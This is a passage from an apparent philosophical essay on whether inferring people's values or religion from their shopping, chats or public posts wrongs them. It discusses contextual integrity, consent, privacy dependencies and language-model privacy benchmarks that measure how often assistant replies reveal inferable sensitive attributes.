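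Mainz argues instead that X-rays trouble people, and predictions mostly don't, because the snoop with the X-ray had no right to look into the safe, whereas someone making a prediction may legitimately hold all the facts behind it. Mainz admits that this isn't enough to answer Munch satisfactorily. The explanation does distinguish the two cases, but if the X-ray is wrong because of what the owner loses, a good prediction causes just as great a loss.

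Dan's guess is an awkward case for Munch, though. Dan would have wronged Ruth if he had steamed open her postal vote. His guess might be just as reliable as the ballot paper if she sometimes changes her mind in the polling booth, yet guessing seems nothing like opening her post. This doesn't refute Munch, who claims only that some predictions are as objectionable as an X-ray, but it does suggest that the strength of the evidence doesn't decide whether an inference wrongs someone.

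A later proposal, from Munch's *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, may explain the difference. Munch argues that every act that violates the right to privacy is a case of inquiry, which means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps to get it. Steaming open an envelope is inquiry, but looking up to stretch a stiff neck and happening to see that it is about to rain is not. Dan's realisation was more like the second case. Not all inquiry violates the right, since people inquire into one another's lives all the time and mostly do no harm by it.

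Munch also defends Thomson's observation that a neighbour who acquires a device for seeing through walls violates no one's privacy until they point it at someone's house. A shop with five years of receipts is much like that neighbour, and running a model to find out what its customers value would be like pointing the device at a house. If the comparison holds, a refuser can consistently let the shop keep the receipts and object to the inference.

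### Control over how one appears

Some grounds for complaint do not depend on secrecy. The oldest is that people are entitled to decide how they present themselves. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), Warren and Brandeis argued that the common law lets each person determine "to what extent his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions shall be communicated to others". They wanted feelings shown in conduct, conversation or facial expression to have the same protection as feelings expressed in writing. Value learning uses conduct as evidence. But Warren and Brandeis were concerned with newspapers, and they described a right against publication. If a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, nobody who finds the diary may publish that fact. Under their argument, he has no complaint against a reader who silently concludes that the marriage is in trouble.

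In "What Is the Right to Privacy?" (2015), Andrei Marmor goes further, holding that the right protects people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves, including the ability to show different sides of themselves to different people. Others violate this right when, without adequate justification, they manipulate a person's surroundings so that the person can no longer control what to reveal to whom. The shopper who talks about animals at work but not at the till has this interest. Dan, however, hasn't manipulated Ruth's surroundings, and she can't reasonably expect to control what an attentive friend infers about her.

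One inference by one company may not change anyone's surroundings either. But if every shop could work out its customers' politics from their groceries, Ruth could no longer buy food without showing the shop how she votes, unless she paid cash or disguised her shopping. She would have lost the ability to show one side of herself and not another, even though no single inference would have taken it away. This suggests that scale matters on Marmor's account, even if nobody ever misuses an estimate.

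However, control may be the wrong way to understand privacy. Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, imagines a housemate who secretly scrambles someone's emails so that friends abroad never learn that the sender has fallen in love. The sender has lost control over self-presentation, but nobody has learned anything, so it would be odd to call this a breach of privacy. Menges proposes instead that others should not make personal information flow unless the flow expresses, and does not conflict with, the person's "deep self", meaning roughly what the person stably wants for its own sake. Someone with a settled dislike of having their values inferred could appeal to this account, but it may cover too much. If forming a conclusion counts as making information flow, then Dan infringes Ruth's right the moment he realises how she votes. If it doesn't count, the account doesn't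 apply to inferences that people keep to themselves.

In *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, Susser argues that privacy is about drawing boundaries between what others should and should not know, and that people draw them by revealing things as well as by concealing them. Someone who tells a company not to infer their values is drawing such a boundary without keeping anything secret.

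In "Concealment and Exposure" (1998), Thomas Nagel writes that exposure is "disqualifying" whether or not it leads anyone to disapprove, so an observer's kindness doesn't remedy it. This seems to support the refuser more strongly, but much of the essay concerns what people know about each other and leave unacknowledged. Two colleagues may each know what the other thinks of their work, and get along because neither mentions it. Nagel's argument would have more force against a chatbot that announced its conclusion about someone's values in the middle of an unrelated conversation than against one that did not state it.

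### Being predicted instead of asked

Another complaint is that the person making the inference should have asked. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding people. In ordinary relationships we take what others do personally, and so feel gratitude, resentment and hurt. We can also take an objective attitude and see the other person as something to manage, treat or take precautions against. If we do, we can no longer argue with them and can only try to anticipate or influence what they will do.

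In "How Can Beliefs Wrong?" (2018), Berislav Marušić and Stephen White argue that people who have a relationship with us can wrong us by thinking about us as a detached observer would. A husband who says he will keep a promise expects his wife to take his word for it, and may feel wronged if she instead calculates the odds from his record. Extended to values, the argument would be that a person has a special standing to say what matters to her, and that inferring it without asking her bypasses that standing and is disrespectful even when the inference is right.

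The last step is doubtful. Strawson himself thought that people could take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, if only out of curiosity or for relief from the strains of involvement. And much of the inferring that friends do is a form of attention. Someone who chooses a good birthday present has usually inferred what the other person cares about, and having to ask would rather spoil the present. Dan's guess may have come from twenty years of listening to Ruth. He would wrong her if she told him how she votes, and why, and he treated what she said as just another piece of evidence to set beside the newspaper, because he would be putting his inference in place of her answer.

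Nobody expects a food shop to be grateful or hurt, so it's hard to see how a shop could fail its customers by being detached. A chatbot that talks like a friend, as Day did, might fail people in this way. The people who chatted with Day knew they were in a study, but someone who learned only afterwards that a model had estimated their values from such chats might reasonably feel that the friendliness had been a pretence. However, this complaint applies only to people who would have liked to be asked about their values, and many people who object to inference presumably don't want to be asked either.

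### A self that no model completes

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues in "Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self" (2019) that no one can fully compute a self, because people become who they are partly by anticipating and responding to how others see them. Her argument gives a reason to distrust even a correct estimate, since someone could have computed other profiles from the same life, and the person may change on learning of the estimate. If Ruth heard that she was a typical voter for her party, she might start to wonder whether she wanted to be.

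Something like this happened to the student who came to agree with a model's low estimate of how much national security mattered to him. Seeing such an estimate can evidently change how people describe themselves, so Hildebrandt has good reason to worry about who makes it.

But an estimate need not be complete to be correct. Dan is right about how Ruth votes now even if she votes differently in five years. An estimate also can't influence who she becomes if she never hears of it and nobody acts on it. The argument applies to profiles that people see or that affect what they are offered. Hildebrandt's remedy also fits that concern better than it fits the refuser's. She wants profilers to develop rival models of the same person and let people contest them, which would mean more inference about Ruth.

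### Whether a belief alone can wrong someone

Thomson's claim about "simply knowing" counts against people who object to having their values inferred. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder challenge that claim in "Doxastic Wronging" (2018), where "doxastic" means "about belief". In their best-known example, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception where another guest spilled wine on the alcoholic's sleeve. The alcoholic's spouse smells the wine and concludes that the alcoholic has been drinking. The alcoholic feels wronged by that belief, before the spouse has said or done anything about it.

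The usual objection is that beliefs should depend only on evidence, and the spouse had plenty. Basu and Schroeder reply that a belief that could wrong someone requires more evidence. That would explain how the spouse could be at fault without having to ignore the evidence. Mainz calls the view controversial, but people do apologise for what they have thought of one another, and it would be strange if they were all confused.

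The belief about the drinking was false, however, and the inference considered here is true. In "When Beliefs Wrong" (2018), Schroeder argues that beliefs wrong people only if they are false and diminish the person they are about. If so, accurate inferences wrong nobody. Basu disagrees in "The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs" (2019). She describes a waiter who correctly predicts from statistics that a Black diner will tip poorly, and she holds that he has wronged the diner anyway.

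Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, suggests a way to explain such cases. Discrimination is wrong because of the grounds on which someone treats others worse. On Schneider's view, privacy violations are likewise states of belief or knowledge that are wrong because they rest on illicit reasons. Inferring Ruth's politics from her ethnicity might then wrong her, while inferring them from her newspaper would not. But someone who accepts this view objects only to certain kinds of evidence, and may have no objection to inference itself.

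Munch comes closer to supporting a refuser, arguing that privacy can sometimes require people to suspend judgement about one another's affairs. This assumes that people have enough control over their beliefs to do so. Munch acknowledges that the assumption is contested, and that a follower of Thomson could take the argument as a reason to reject its premises. Dan could perhaps have made himself think about something else, but he would already have known by the time he thought of doing so.

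This may not apply to machines, since a figure of 0.64 in a shop's database is not a belief in anyone's mind. Mainz points out to readers who think thoughts can violate rights that Tim's computer did the inferring for him. One could reply that the company believes what its database contains, since groups may be able to know things. But a refuser doesn't need that argument, because running the software is an act, and acts can wrong people whether or not thoughts can. Beliefs are hard to condemn because people don't choose to form them and should be free to think what they like. Those reasons apply to Dan, but not to a company that decided to build a model.

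The machine's inference also lacks much of what makes a person's belief hurtful. The alcoholic minds the spouse's belief because it is the spouse's. A number that no person reads can't hurt in that way. So the company doesn't have Dan's excuses, but it may also harm Ruth less.

### From one friend to millions of strangers

Mainz denies that scale makes any difference in principle. People infer one another's politics all the time, and if they violate no rights, then neither does Facebook when it does the same to a great many people. (Mainz's example involves inferences from what a person's friends disclose, which raises a further problem about consent.) Mainz is right that numbers alone make no difference, since repeating an innocent act a million times does not make it wrong. But a company that infers the politics of a million people is doing something different from what Dan did.

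Unlike Dan, the company was trying to find something out about Ruth. Ruth also knows a great deal about Dan, and could guess his politics in return, tease him about his theories or stop inviting him round, whereas she may not even know which companies hold an estimate of her. Friendship may also entitle Dan to his opinion. Munch quotes the philosopher James Rachels, who thought that a fact about us is someone's business if a specific social relationship "entitles them to know". For instance, our finances are our bank's business but not our neighbour's. Twenty years of friendship plausibly make Ruth's outlook on life partly Dan's business, but selling her lentils doesn't make it the company's. Contextual integrity is a general theory based on a similar idea.

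The conditions of the thought experiment are also hard to meet at scale. Dan can be right about Ruth and do nothing with his conclusion, but a system that is right about 95% of ten million people is wrong about 500,000 of them, and its makers can't choose to draw only the correct conclusions. If Schroeder is right about false beliefs and something similar holds for a company's records, a policy of inferring people's values may wrong some people even if it does not wrong Ruth. Companies also seldom pay for estimates they never intend to use. Austria's postal service came fairly close to inference alone when it calculated which political parties people were likely to favour, but it did so to sell advertising.

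In 2014 the Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, released an app called Samaritans Radar. As Rumbold and Wilson describe it, the app monitored the public tweets of everyone its user followed on Twitter, without telling them, and alerted the user when someone seemed to be going through a hard time. The charity explained that the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue", which is the waiver argument. Within days there was a petition against the app, and the charity took it offline permanently nine days after launch. Many of the same people would probably have been touched if a friend had read their tweets and phoned. Because Radar passed its conclusions on, the protest can't show that people minded the inference alone, but it does show that good intentions and public data did little to reassure them.

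Neither Ruth nor the people on Twitter had said beforehand that they did not want anyone to draw these conclusions. Suppose Ruth had asked Dan not to try to work out how she votes. A request does not always create a duty, and this one would be hard to honour because Dan would have to control what he thinks over dinner. She could hardly blame him for guessing, though she could blame him for investigating. A company could honour the same request by not running a program on her records. Ignoring her might wrong her even if Thomson and Mainz are right about privacy, because the company would be overriding a clear request about her own life that it could easily have granted. How easily depends on what the inference was for and how much worse the company could serve her without it.

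## Contextual integrity and inferred information

Most people tell their doctor things they would keep from their employer. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, built a theory of privacy on such habits in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She counted shoppers' loyalty cards among the everyday cases where people's intuitions were unsettled. On her theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting it came from, so privacy is not the same as secrecy or control over one's data. That might explain why it is acceptable for Dan to know Ruth's politics but not for the food shop to know them, if the theory also covers information that is inferred rather than shared.

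### Judging a flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information by five parameters: the person the information is about (the subject), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information passes. When a patient tells a doctor about a rash, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the type is a symptom, and the transmission principle is medical confidentiality. Other transmission principles include consent, purchase, a court's warrant and reciprocity. An analysis has to specify all five parameters, because changing one can change whether the flow is appropriate. For example, someone who defends a street camera by saying that passers-by could see the same things overlooks the transmission principle, because people can see which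 passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching through a camera.

Norms belong to settings such as health care, education and commerce, which have their own roles, activities and, above all, purposes. Some norms are laws, and others are unwritten customs, such as not asking colleagues what they earn. Surprise or anger at a breach is one sign that an unwritten norm exists. Researchers also look for norms with surveys, in which they describe a flow of information, vary its parameters and ask whether it is acceptable. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) builds on this method, testing anonymity, confidentiality, consent and getting something in return as transmission principles for chatbot data.

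A new practice that breaks a norm is suspect but may still be justified. Nissenbaum gives the existing norm the benefit of the doubt, since it probably reflects a compromise that people have already reached, and then compares the two in three layers. She asks who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness and freedom of thought, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. If hospitals began selling diagnoses to employers, employers would gain, patients would lose, and turning down sick applicants might be unfair. Under the third layer, the sales would also harm health care, because patients who expected them would lie to their doctors or stay away. But Nissenbaum accepts that the purposes of health care may also justify telling public health officials about an illness against the patient's wishes.

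### Whether an inference is a flow

Nissenbaum rejects the reasoning, common among companies and much like Mainz's Inference Principle, that anyone who lawfully holds receipts may conclude whatever the receipts show. She describes data as a food chain, in which conclusions such as a pregnancy are drawn from lower-level facts such as vitamin purchases, and argues that the norms for those facts do not automatically apply to the conclusions. If people expect Facebook to know their sexual orientation only when they post it, Facebook breaches that expectation by inferring it from their friendships. She compares this to a fertiliser bomb, whose ingredients are harmless separately and used to be easy to buy. The comparison shows that permission to have the parts does not include permission to combine them. However, it helps people who do not want their values inferred less than it seems to, because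 a bomb is objectionable for its effects, while they object even to an estimate that has none.

Her definition of a flow causes more trouble. A flow is the passage of information from one party to another, but a shop that runs a model over five years of old receipts receives nothing it didn't already have. One could treat the customer as an unwitting sender, like someone filmed by a street camera, and say the shop has received information of the type "religion" on the terms "worked out without asking". This keeps all five parameters, and it seems to be how Nissenbaum reads the Facebook case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats an inference as a flow. In its example, a woman gives her name and address for a loan, and an AI agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. It calls the inference an information flow "she did not initiate and could not have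 refused". But the timing is odd, since the shop's customer may have sent the receipts years before anyone had a model that could infer religion from them.

Alternatively, the theory could cover what recipients do with information as well as how they get it. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Inferring religion would then be a use of the receipts, and a norm could forbid it without anyone having to identify a sender. She, Datta and others have also worked on accounting for where information comes from, for cases where its type no longer gives enough protection. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that different norms apply to generating, retaining and transmitting an inference. A refuser needs a norm about generating inferences, which the original five parameters don't clearly provide.

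*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) goes further, claiming that the theory excludes inferred information altogether. That is too strong, because Nissenbaum has an answer when the inferred information is something people understand, such as a pregnancy. She has much more difficulty with what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks and motion-sensor readings, which mean nothing to people until someone interprets them. People don't have norms about clicks the way they do about symptoms and salaries. If a recommender went straight from clicks to a ranking, it might treat religious customers differently without labelling anyone religious, and it would be hard to say which norm it had broken.

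In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute the claim that machines can infer anything from anything, which would leave little point in protecting particular types of information. A typical model of political views, they point out, learns from users who state their party and then labels everyone else by resemblance to them, with no account of why the data should bear on politics. They ask whether a model that tells Democrats from Republicans by their faces, with 72% accuracy, should count as working. This is a fair criticism of the science, but a campaign can benefit from sorting voters with 72% accuracy without understanding why the model works. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also concede that appropriate flows of information can still lead to inappropriate ones through inference. They would therefore regulate who receives information and on what terms, as well as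 types of information, much as lawyers already have duties about what they learn from clients.

### One inference in three settings

Suppose Samira is a Muslim who fasts during Ramadan. Her online grocer has records of her buying halal meat and, once a year, many dates. She asks a hospital's chatbot whether her capsules contain gelatine and whether she can take both daily doses after sunset. A political campaign buys her shopping records from a data broker. The grocer, the chatbot and the campaign all correctly infer that she is religious, though she has not told any of them her religion.

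| Parameter | Grocery recommender | Hospital chatbot | Political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Samira as a customer | Samira as a patient | Samira as a voter |
| Sender | Samira, unwittingly, through her orders | Samira, perhaps half-knowingly, through her questions | The broker, which passes on her orders |
| Recipient | The grocer | The hospital | The campaign |
| Type of information | Religion, inferred from food | Religion, inferred from questions about medicine | Religion, inferred from food |
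| Transmission principle | She gave the records to get her shopping | Medical confidentiality | Purchase, without her knowledge |

The hospital's inference is the easiest to defend. Patients expect a hospital to use what they say to treat them, and fasting affects when they can take their medicine, so the inference serves their health care. Passing it to the hospital's fundraisers would be outside that purpose. Even for treatment, the chatbot could ask the patient whether she is fasting, and would get a more reliable answer.

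The campaign has the weakest case, because the recipient, the purpose and the terms all differ from those that applied when Samira bought her food. Nissenbaum argued that when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to try to manipulate voters, it damaged democratic government as well as the users' own interests. A canvasser who asks Samira on her doorstep what she cares about hears only what she decides to say, and she can see who is asking. She lacks that control when a campaign infers her values from her shopping, though a defender might say that campaigns have always wanted to know what voters care about and can't represent them otherwise.

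The grocer's case is less clear. A local butcher would have known that a regular customer was Muslim and stocked what she liked, and few customers would have minded. Nissenbaum would reply that ten people each glimpsing a shopping trolley is different from one company recording it ten times. Samira also knew what the butcher knew about her. And the recommender can use last year's orders to suggest dates in the right month without a label for her religion, so the label gains the grocer little. On balance this counts against the inference, though mainly because a list of Muslim customers could do great harm if it were leaked or misused. Engelmann and Nissenbaum allow that if no norm covers the case, there may be no settled answer about whether the flow is appropriate.

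If Samira is a refuser, she objects to all three inferences, which are equally accurate. Contextual integrity gives her a strong objection to the campaign's inference, a weak one to the grocer's and almost none to the hospital's.

### Shared norms and one person's refusal

This unevenness is deliberate. Nissenbaum does not presume in general that information should be stopped, and shared norms decide between cases. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue that even a survey of what most people prefer does not establish a norm, so one person's wish doesn't either. Norms also change. If people get used to chatbots inferring their values, as the fairly comfortable ratings from Monteiro and colleagues' participants suggest they might, a refuser could lose the theory's support even though the inferences had not changed. *What's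 Privacy Good for?* quotes Van de Poel's complaint that the theory's "inherent conservatism" can justify bad technologies that follow established norms.

A refuser's best reply within the theory is probably that some shared norms give weight to individual wishes. Most people drop a subject when a friend asks them to, and anyone who keeps probing is rude by shared standards, not just the friend's. Consent is the most familiar transmission principle that depends on what someone wants, but a norm could also permit inference only if the person has not objected. The refuser would then have to show that such a norm applies to shops and chatbots, or ought to, which is much easier than showing that all inference is wrong.

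Another reply is that an estimate of someone's values applies beyond the setting the evidence came from. From a customer's purchases of lentils, a shop may learn something about how they vote, give to charity and bring up children. On Nissenbaum's theory, that is a reason to be warier of estimating values than of predicting next week's shopping. But a shop that used the estimate only to recommend food would keep it within its setting, and someone who does not want their values inferred would still object.

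The refuser can also challenge the norm itself. Nissenbaum acknowledges the criticism that practices become entrenched because they suit the powerful, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu quote her warning that norms can reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". In the second layer, the refuser could argue that living without anyone estimating one's values is part of freedom of thought, even if most people don't care about it. But *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports the criticism that the theory gives little guidance on whose values matter or how to weigh them. If that is right, the refuser could make the argument, but the theory would give little help in deciding whether it should win. Nissenbaum puts the burden of proof on companies, which must show that their computations cause no harm and meet people's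 expectations. This helps the refuser where no norm has settled, although an accurate, private and helpful estimate might meet that test.

### Testing language models against the theory

Computer scientists have readily adopted contextual integrity, and *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard framework. They mostly test whether an assistant reveals information it should withhold, rather than whether it should have made an inference. In PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios, a model has access to a user's emails or contacts and has to write a message. A second model judges how helpful the message is and which sensitive items it reveals. Developers use such tests on new models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model that runs on users' own devices, includes PrivacyLens and CIMemories, which measures whether a model reveals personal details in the wrong contexts.

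Some newer tests follow the theory more closely. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), one language model seeks private information from another, and the scenarios distinguish whether the setting calls for the information from whether the asker has the right role. For example, a doctor might ask about someone's medication at a job interview. The doctor would be entitled to that information in another setting, but here the other model should decline to share it. *CI-Work* (2026) gave nine leading models office tasks that mixed details the recipient needed with details to hold back. The models were more cautious about sharing information in some directions than in others, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had a rudimentary understanding of hierarchy and of the line between a company and outsiders.

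*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's message lets the recipient infer something that the message doesn't state. The researchers gave five models a memory about a fictional user, with 27 everyday facts and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, Judaism or Islam. Each model answered routine requests about hotels, travel, meals or scheduling. Another language model then read only the reply and made as many as three guesses about the writer. The researchers left out cases in which the task required the sensitive information. They also subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memory contained no sensitive records from the rate when it did.

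| Model | Guessed, no privacy instruction | Guessed, with instruction | Named outright, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40.8% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 26.1% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.4% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.7% | 27.4% | 2.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.3% | 37.4% | 14.7% |

An instruction not to overshare therefore helped a good deal and reduced the share of replies that met the user's stated needs by at most 2.3 percentage points. But the models still included clues, such as a request for blackout curtains from someone with insomnia. The figures overstate the risk from any single message, because a case counted if even one of five sampled replies gave the attribute away. The gap between naming and guessing also comes partly from how naming was counted. The researchers searched only for "Jewish", "Judaism" and "Jew", so a reply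 that asked for a kosher meal did not count as naming Judaism.

More important for a refuser, GPT-6.1 Sol's replies revealed the illness or religion almost as often after the researchers removed its name from the records (20.6%) as before (21.0%), counting only the first guess. A company that agrees to store observations but no conclusions may therefore still send messages from which other people draw those conclusions.

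Huang and colleagues count every such guess as a privacy violation, whoever makes it. On Nissenbaum's theory, whether a guess violates privacy would depend on the recipient, since a hotel kitchen may have good reason to know that a guest keeps kosher and an employer's travel office may not. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu had already criticized nine earlier studies in this way. Seven of the nine specified all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow rather than as preventing leaks or obeying the law. All nine used statutes, survey answers or general instructions to share as little as possible, rather than actual norms. Laws and norms can differ, since it can be legal to photograph a stranger on a train and still violate that person's privacy. None of the studies examined whether the norms were legitimate or tested whether rewording a question changed a model's answer.

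In the researchers' defence, a test needs an answer key, and nobody has a list of a society's norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the studies are still useful if their claims are narrowed. But using majority opinion as the answer key disadvantages refusers, because a model can then score perfectly even if its answers reflect no dissenting views. Leaving out the question of legitimacy also removes the stage at which dissenters could argue that the majority is wrong.

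In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) call contextual integrity "a distant ideal", but they rely heavily on Shvartzshnaider and Duddu here, so this is not independent confirmation. They also reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models, and more than three quarters propose one method for every use. All 11 publicly available tools they found also use one method throughout. That fits badly with a theory in which norms depend on the setting, because Samira might ask one chatbot about her capsules, her shopping and whom to vote for. Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate systems for separate purposes where possible, such as ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare. Separation would make it clearer which norms apply to Samira's questions, but a health chatbot could still infer her religion from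 her question about gelatine, and the norms of health care would probably allow it.

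## Consent when other people's data reveal you

Even if the norms of health care allow a chatbot to infer Samira's religion, she might expect it to ask her first. Most privacy law gives people a say through consent, but withholding hers doesn't stop the hospital from learning what a question about gelatine suggests, because it can learn that from other patients who asked the same question and also stated their religion.

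### What happens when people say nothing

Consent means giving permission, so someone who does nothing has not consented. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sets out the conditions for consent in *Consent under GDPR* (2026). People must have a real choice, know what they are agreeing to, agree to each purpose separately and do something that clearly signals agreement, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

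Under an opt-out rule, a company can go ahead unless the person tells it to stop. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, describes this as the usual approach in the United States, where companies post a privacy notice and treat continued use of the service as agreement. A person who has a right to object must also act first, and the objection may fail. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*, people must give reasons that relate to their own situation, and outside direct marketing the company may continue if it has compelling reasons of its own. People who don't want their values inferred but never say so are therefore protected only where the company must get their consent first.

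Few people change a default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in a shopping mall. Researchers gave some people a $10 gift card that would not link purchases to their names and others a $12 card that would, then offered to let them swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to switch to the anonymous one.

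In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined about 3.4 million websites in five central European countries and found an even larger gap in how many told AI companies not to train on their pages. On platforms that added this opt-out by default, 60% to 95% of sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. Platform defaults account for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, and many of those site owners may have no opinion about AI training. Likewise, someone who has never opted out of profiling may dislike it but not have found the setting.

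*California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026), a notice from the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, says that opting out site by site can be exhausting, and that from January 2027 every web browser must offer a signal that does it automatically. The signal concerns the sale of personal data, so a shop could honour it and still infer its customers' values from its own receipts.

### Agreeing to a fact and to what it shows

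A shopper who signs up for a loyalty card agrees that the shop may record her lentils. It doesn't follow that she agrees to the shop concluding that she cares about animals. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, give the example of someone who sends a friend a holiday photograph taken on a beach. The friend can tell from the sender's skin that there may be an early cancer, and from the missing wedding ring that the couple probably had a serious quarrel. Munch and Mainz argue that it would be unfair to treat the sender as having permitted these conclusions, because the sender had no reasonable way to foresee them. (They leave open whether anyone has a right against such conclusions in the first place.)

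The company could ask for separate permission to draw conclusions, but nobody can list in advance everything a fact might show. Solove (2013) points out in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that many privacy harms come from pieces of data that different organisations gather and combine over time, so people can't judge the risk of a disclosure without knowing what will happen to it later. In the 2024 article's example, a shopper gets a 10% discount for letting an online retailer track her. She isn't shopping for anything embarrassing that day, but she doesn't know what she will look at next year, or what an algorithm will infer from it and everyone else's data. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, admits he doesn't know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

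Even a complete list of inferences would be too long to use. The software that Monteiro and colleagues built drew an average of 411 inferences from each participant's chats, and hardly anyone would read 411 requests for permission. A company could instead ask permission by subject, such as health or values. This would suit people who want certain subjects left out, but they still wouldn't know which inferences they were agreeing to within the subjects they allowed.

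This weakens the case for fixing consent with better forms much more than it weakens the refuser's position. People who agree need to know what they are agreeing to, but someone who refuses every conclusion about her values doesn't need a list of them, just as a householder can turn away salesmen without knowing what they sell. Her refusal is uninformed too, since she can't foresee the benefits she is giving up, but people don't ordinarily have to be well informed to say no.

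Solove would keep consent, because some people are glad to trade their data for discounts, but would treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak permission that regulators could set aside. Companies would still have duties, including to be loyal and not to thwart people's reasonable expectations. This would help people who clicked "accept" without thinking. It would do less for someone who does not want her values inferred, since even a perfectly loyal company might infer them to serve her better.

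### Learning from the people who agree

In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Communications of the ACM), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue that consent would fail even if everyone understood what they were agreeing to. In their example, analysts at the American retailer Target studied what women on its baby shower registry tended to buy, then searched for similar purchases in other customers' records to find those who were probably pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people disclose determines what a company can infer about the rest. The closer the people who consent come to being a representative sample, the less any one person's refusal matters to the company.

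This is a serious problem for people who protect themselves by withholding data. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that a firm with a predictive model may need only a few facts about someone to predict other facts about them. The problem is a little different for someone who refuses inference, because she can accept that the rule exists as long as nobody applies it to her. Target learned its rule from the women on the registry, but it still had to apply the rule to each of its other customers, and it could have skipped anyone who asked. A refuser still depends entirely on the company's restraint, because withholding her own data won't stop it from learning the rule.

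A privacy dependency exists when what some people disclose lets others learn something about someone else. In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) distinguish three bases for it. The first is social ties. If all Ruth's friends post photographs from the same party's rallies, people may guess how she votes. The second is similarity, which Target could use even if its customers didn't know one another. The third is difference. In *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, Munch and Mainz (2023) describe a couple, Ben and Tim, who share a computer and support opposing parties. Ben names his party on social media. A company that knows that only two people use the computer can then tell which searches are Tim's, and so which party he supports.

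Difference is especially awkward for refusers, because refusing can itself make someone different. If most people disclose something, the few who don't may seem to have something to hide. In her review of Barocas and Levy's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Natalie Ram mentions that the US National Security Agency has treated encryption alone as grounds for keeping and analysing a message.

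### When refusing gives the answer away

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults has a council chatbot that answers questions about bins and parking, and also infers residents' views on local issues from what they write. Three hundred of the adults want the council to take down its street cameras. People who dislike cameras are probably more likely to dislike being analysed, so say that 40% of them tell the chatbot not to infer their views, compared with 10% of everyone else. The chatbot respects every refusal, and we make the generous assumption that it is always right about the people who accept.

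| | Refuse inference | Accept it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the cameras | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not against them | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

If Ruth lives in this town, someone who knows nothing else about her should put the probability that she is against the cameras at 30%. Someone who knows these figures and also learns that she has refused can do better:

$$P(\text{against} \mid \text{refuses}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.19} \approx 0.63$$

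By refusing, Ruth has more than doubled the estimate she didn't want anyone to make.

The chatbot also underestimates opposition to the cameras. Among the 810 people it may analyse, 180 are against them, or 22%, but the true figure for the town is 30%. If the council has promised a review once a quarter of residents object, the cameras will stay without one. The 180 opponents who were happy for the chatbot to analyse them lose the review because other opponents refused.

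Both problems come from the invented gap between the 40% and 10% refusal rates, not from the number of refusers. If 19% of each group had refused, there would still be 190 refusers, but 30% of them would be against the cameras, the same share as among those who accepted. Ruth's refusal would then reveal nothing about her view, but the council could still learn the town's overall opinion from the people who accepted, which is the situation Barocas and Nissenbaum describe.

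Lawenda found that lists of websites drawn from Common Crawl undercount refusals. AI developers get much of their training text from this archive of web pages, which skips any site whose owner has blocked its crawler. Lawenda compared the list of Slovak sites with a random sample of 10,000 names from the country's register of web domains, and calculated that the list misses about a third of the opt-outs.

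Switching inference off by default can hide the people who refuse it among people who never changed the setting. Suppose the council switched it off for 500 residents, chosen without regard to their views, who all left the setting alone, while the other 500 chose as before. Inference would then be off for 595 residents, of whom 210 would be against the cameras, so having it off would raise the probability that a resident was against them only to 35%. But the chatbot would still report 22% opposition, because the people it could analyse would be as unrepresentative as before.

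### Whether the people who agree wrong the people who refuse

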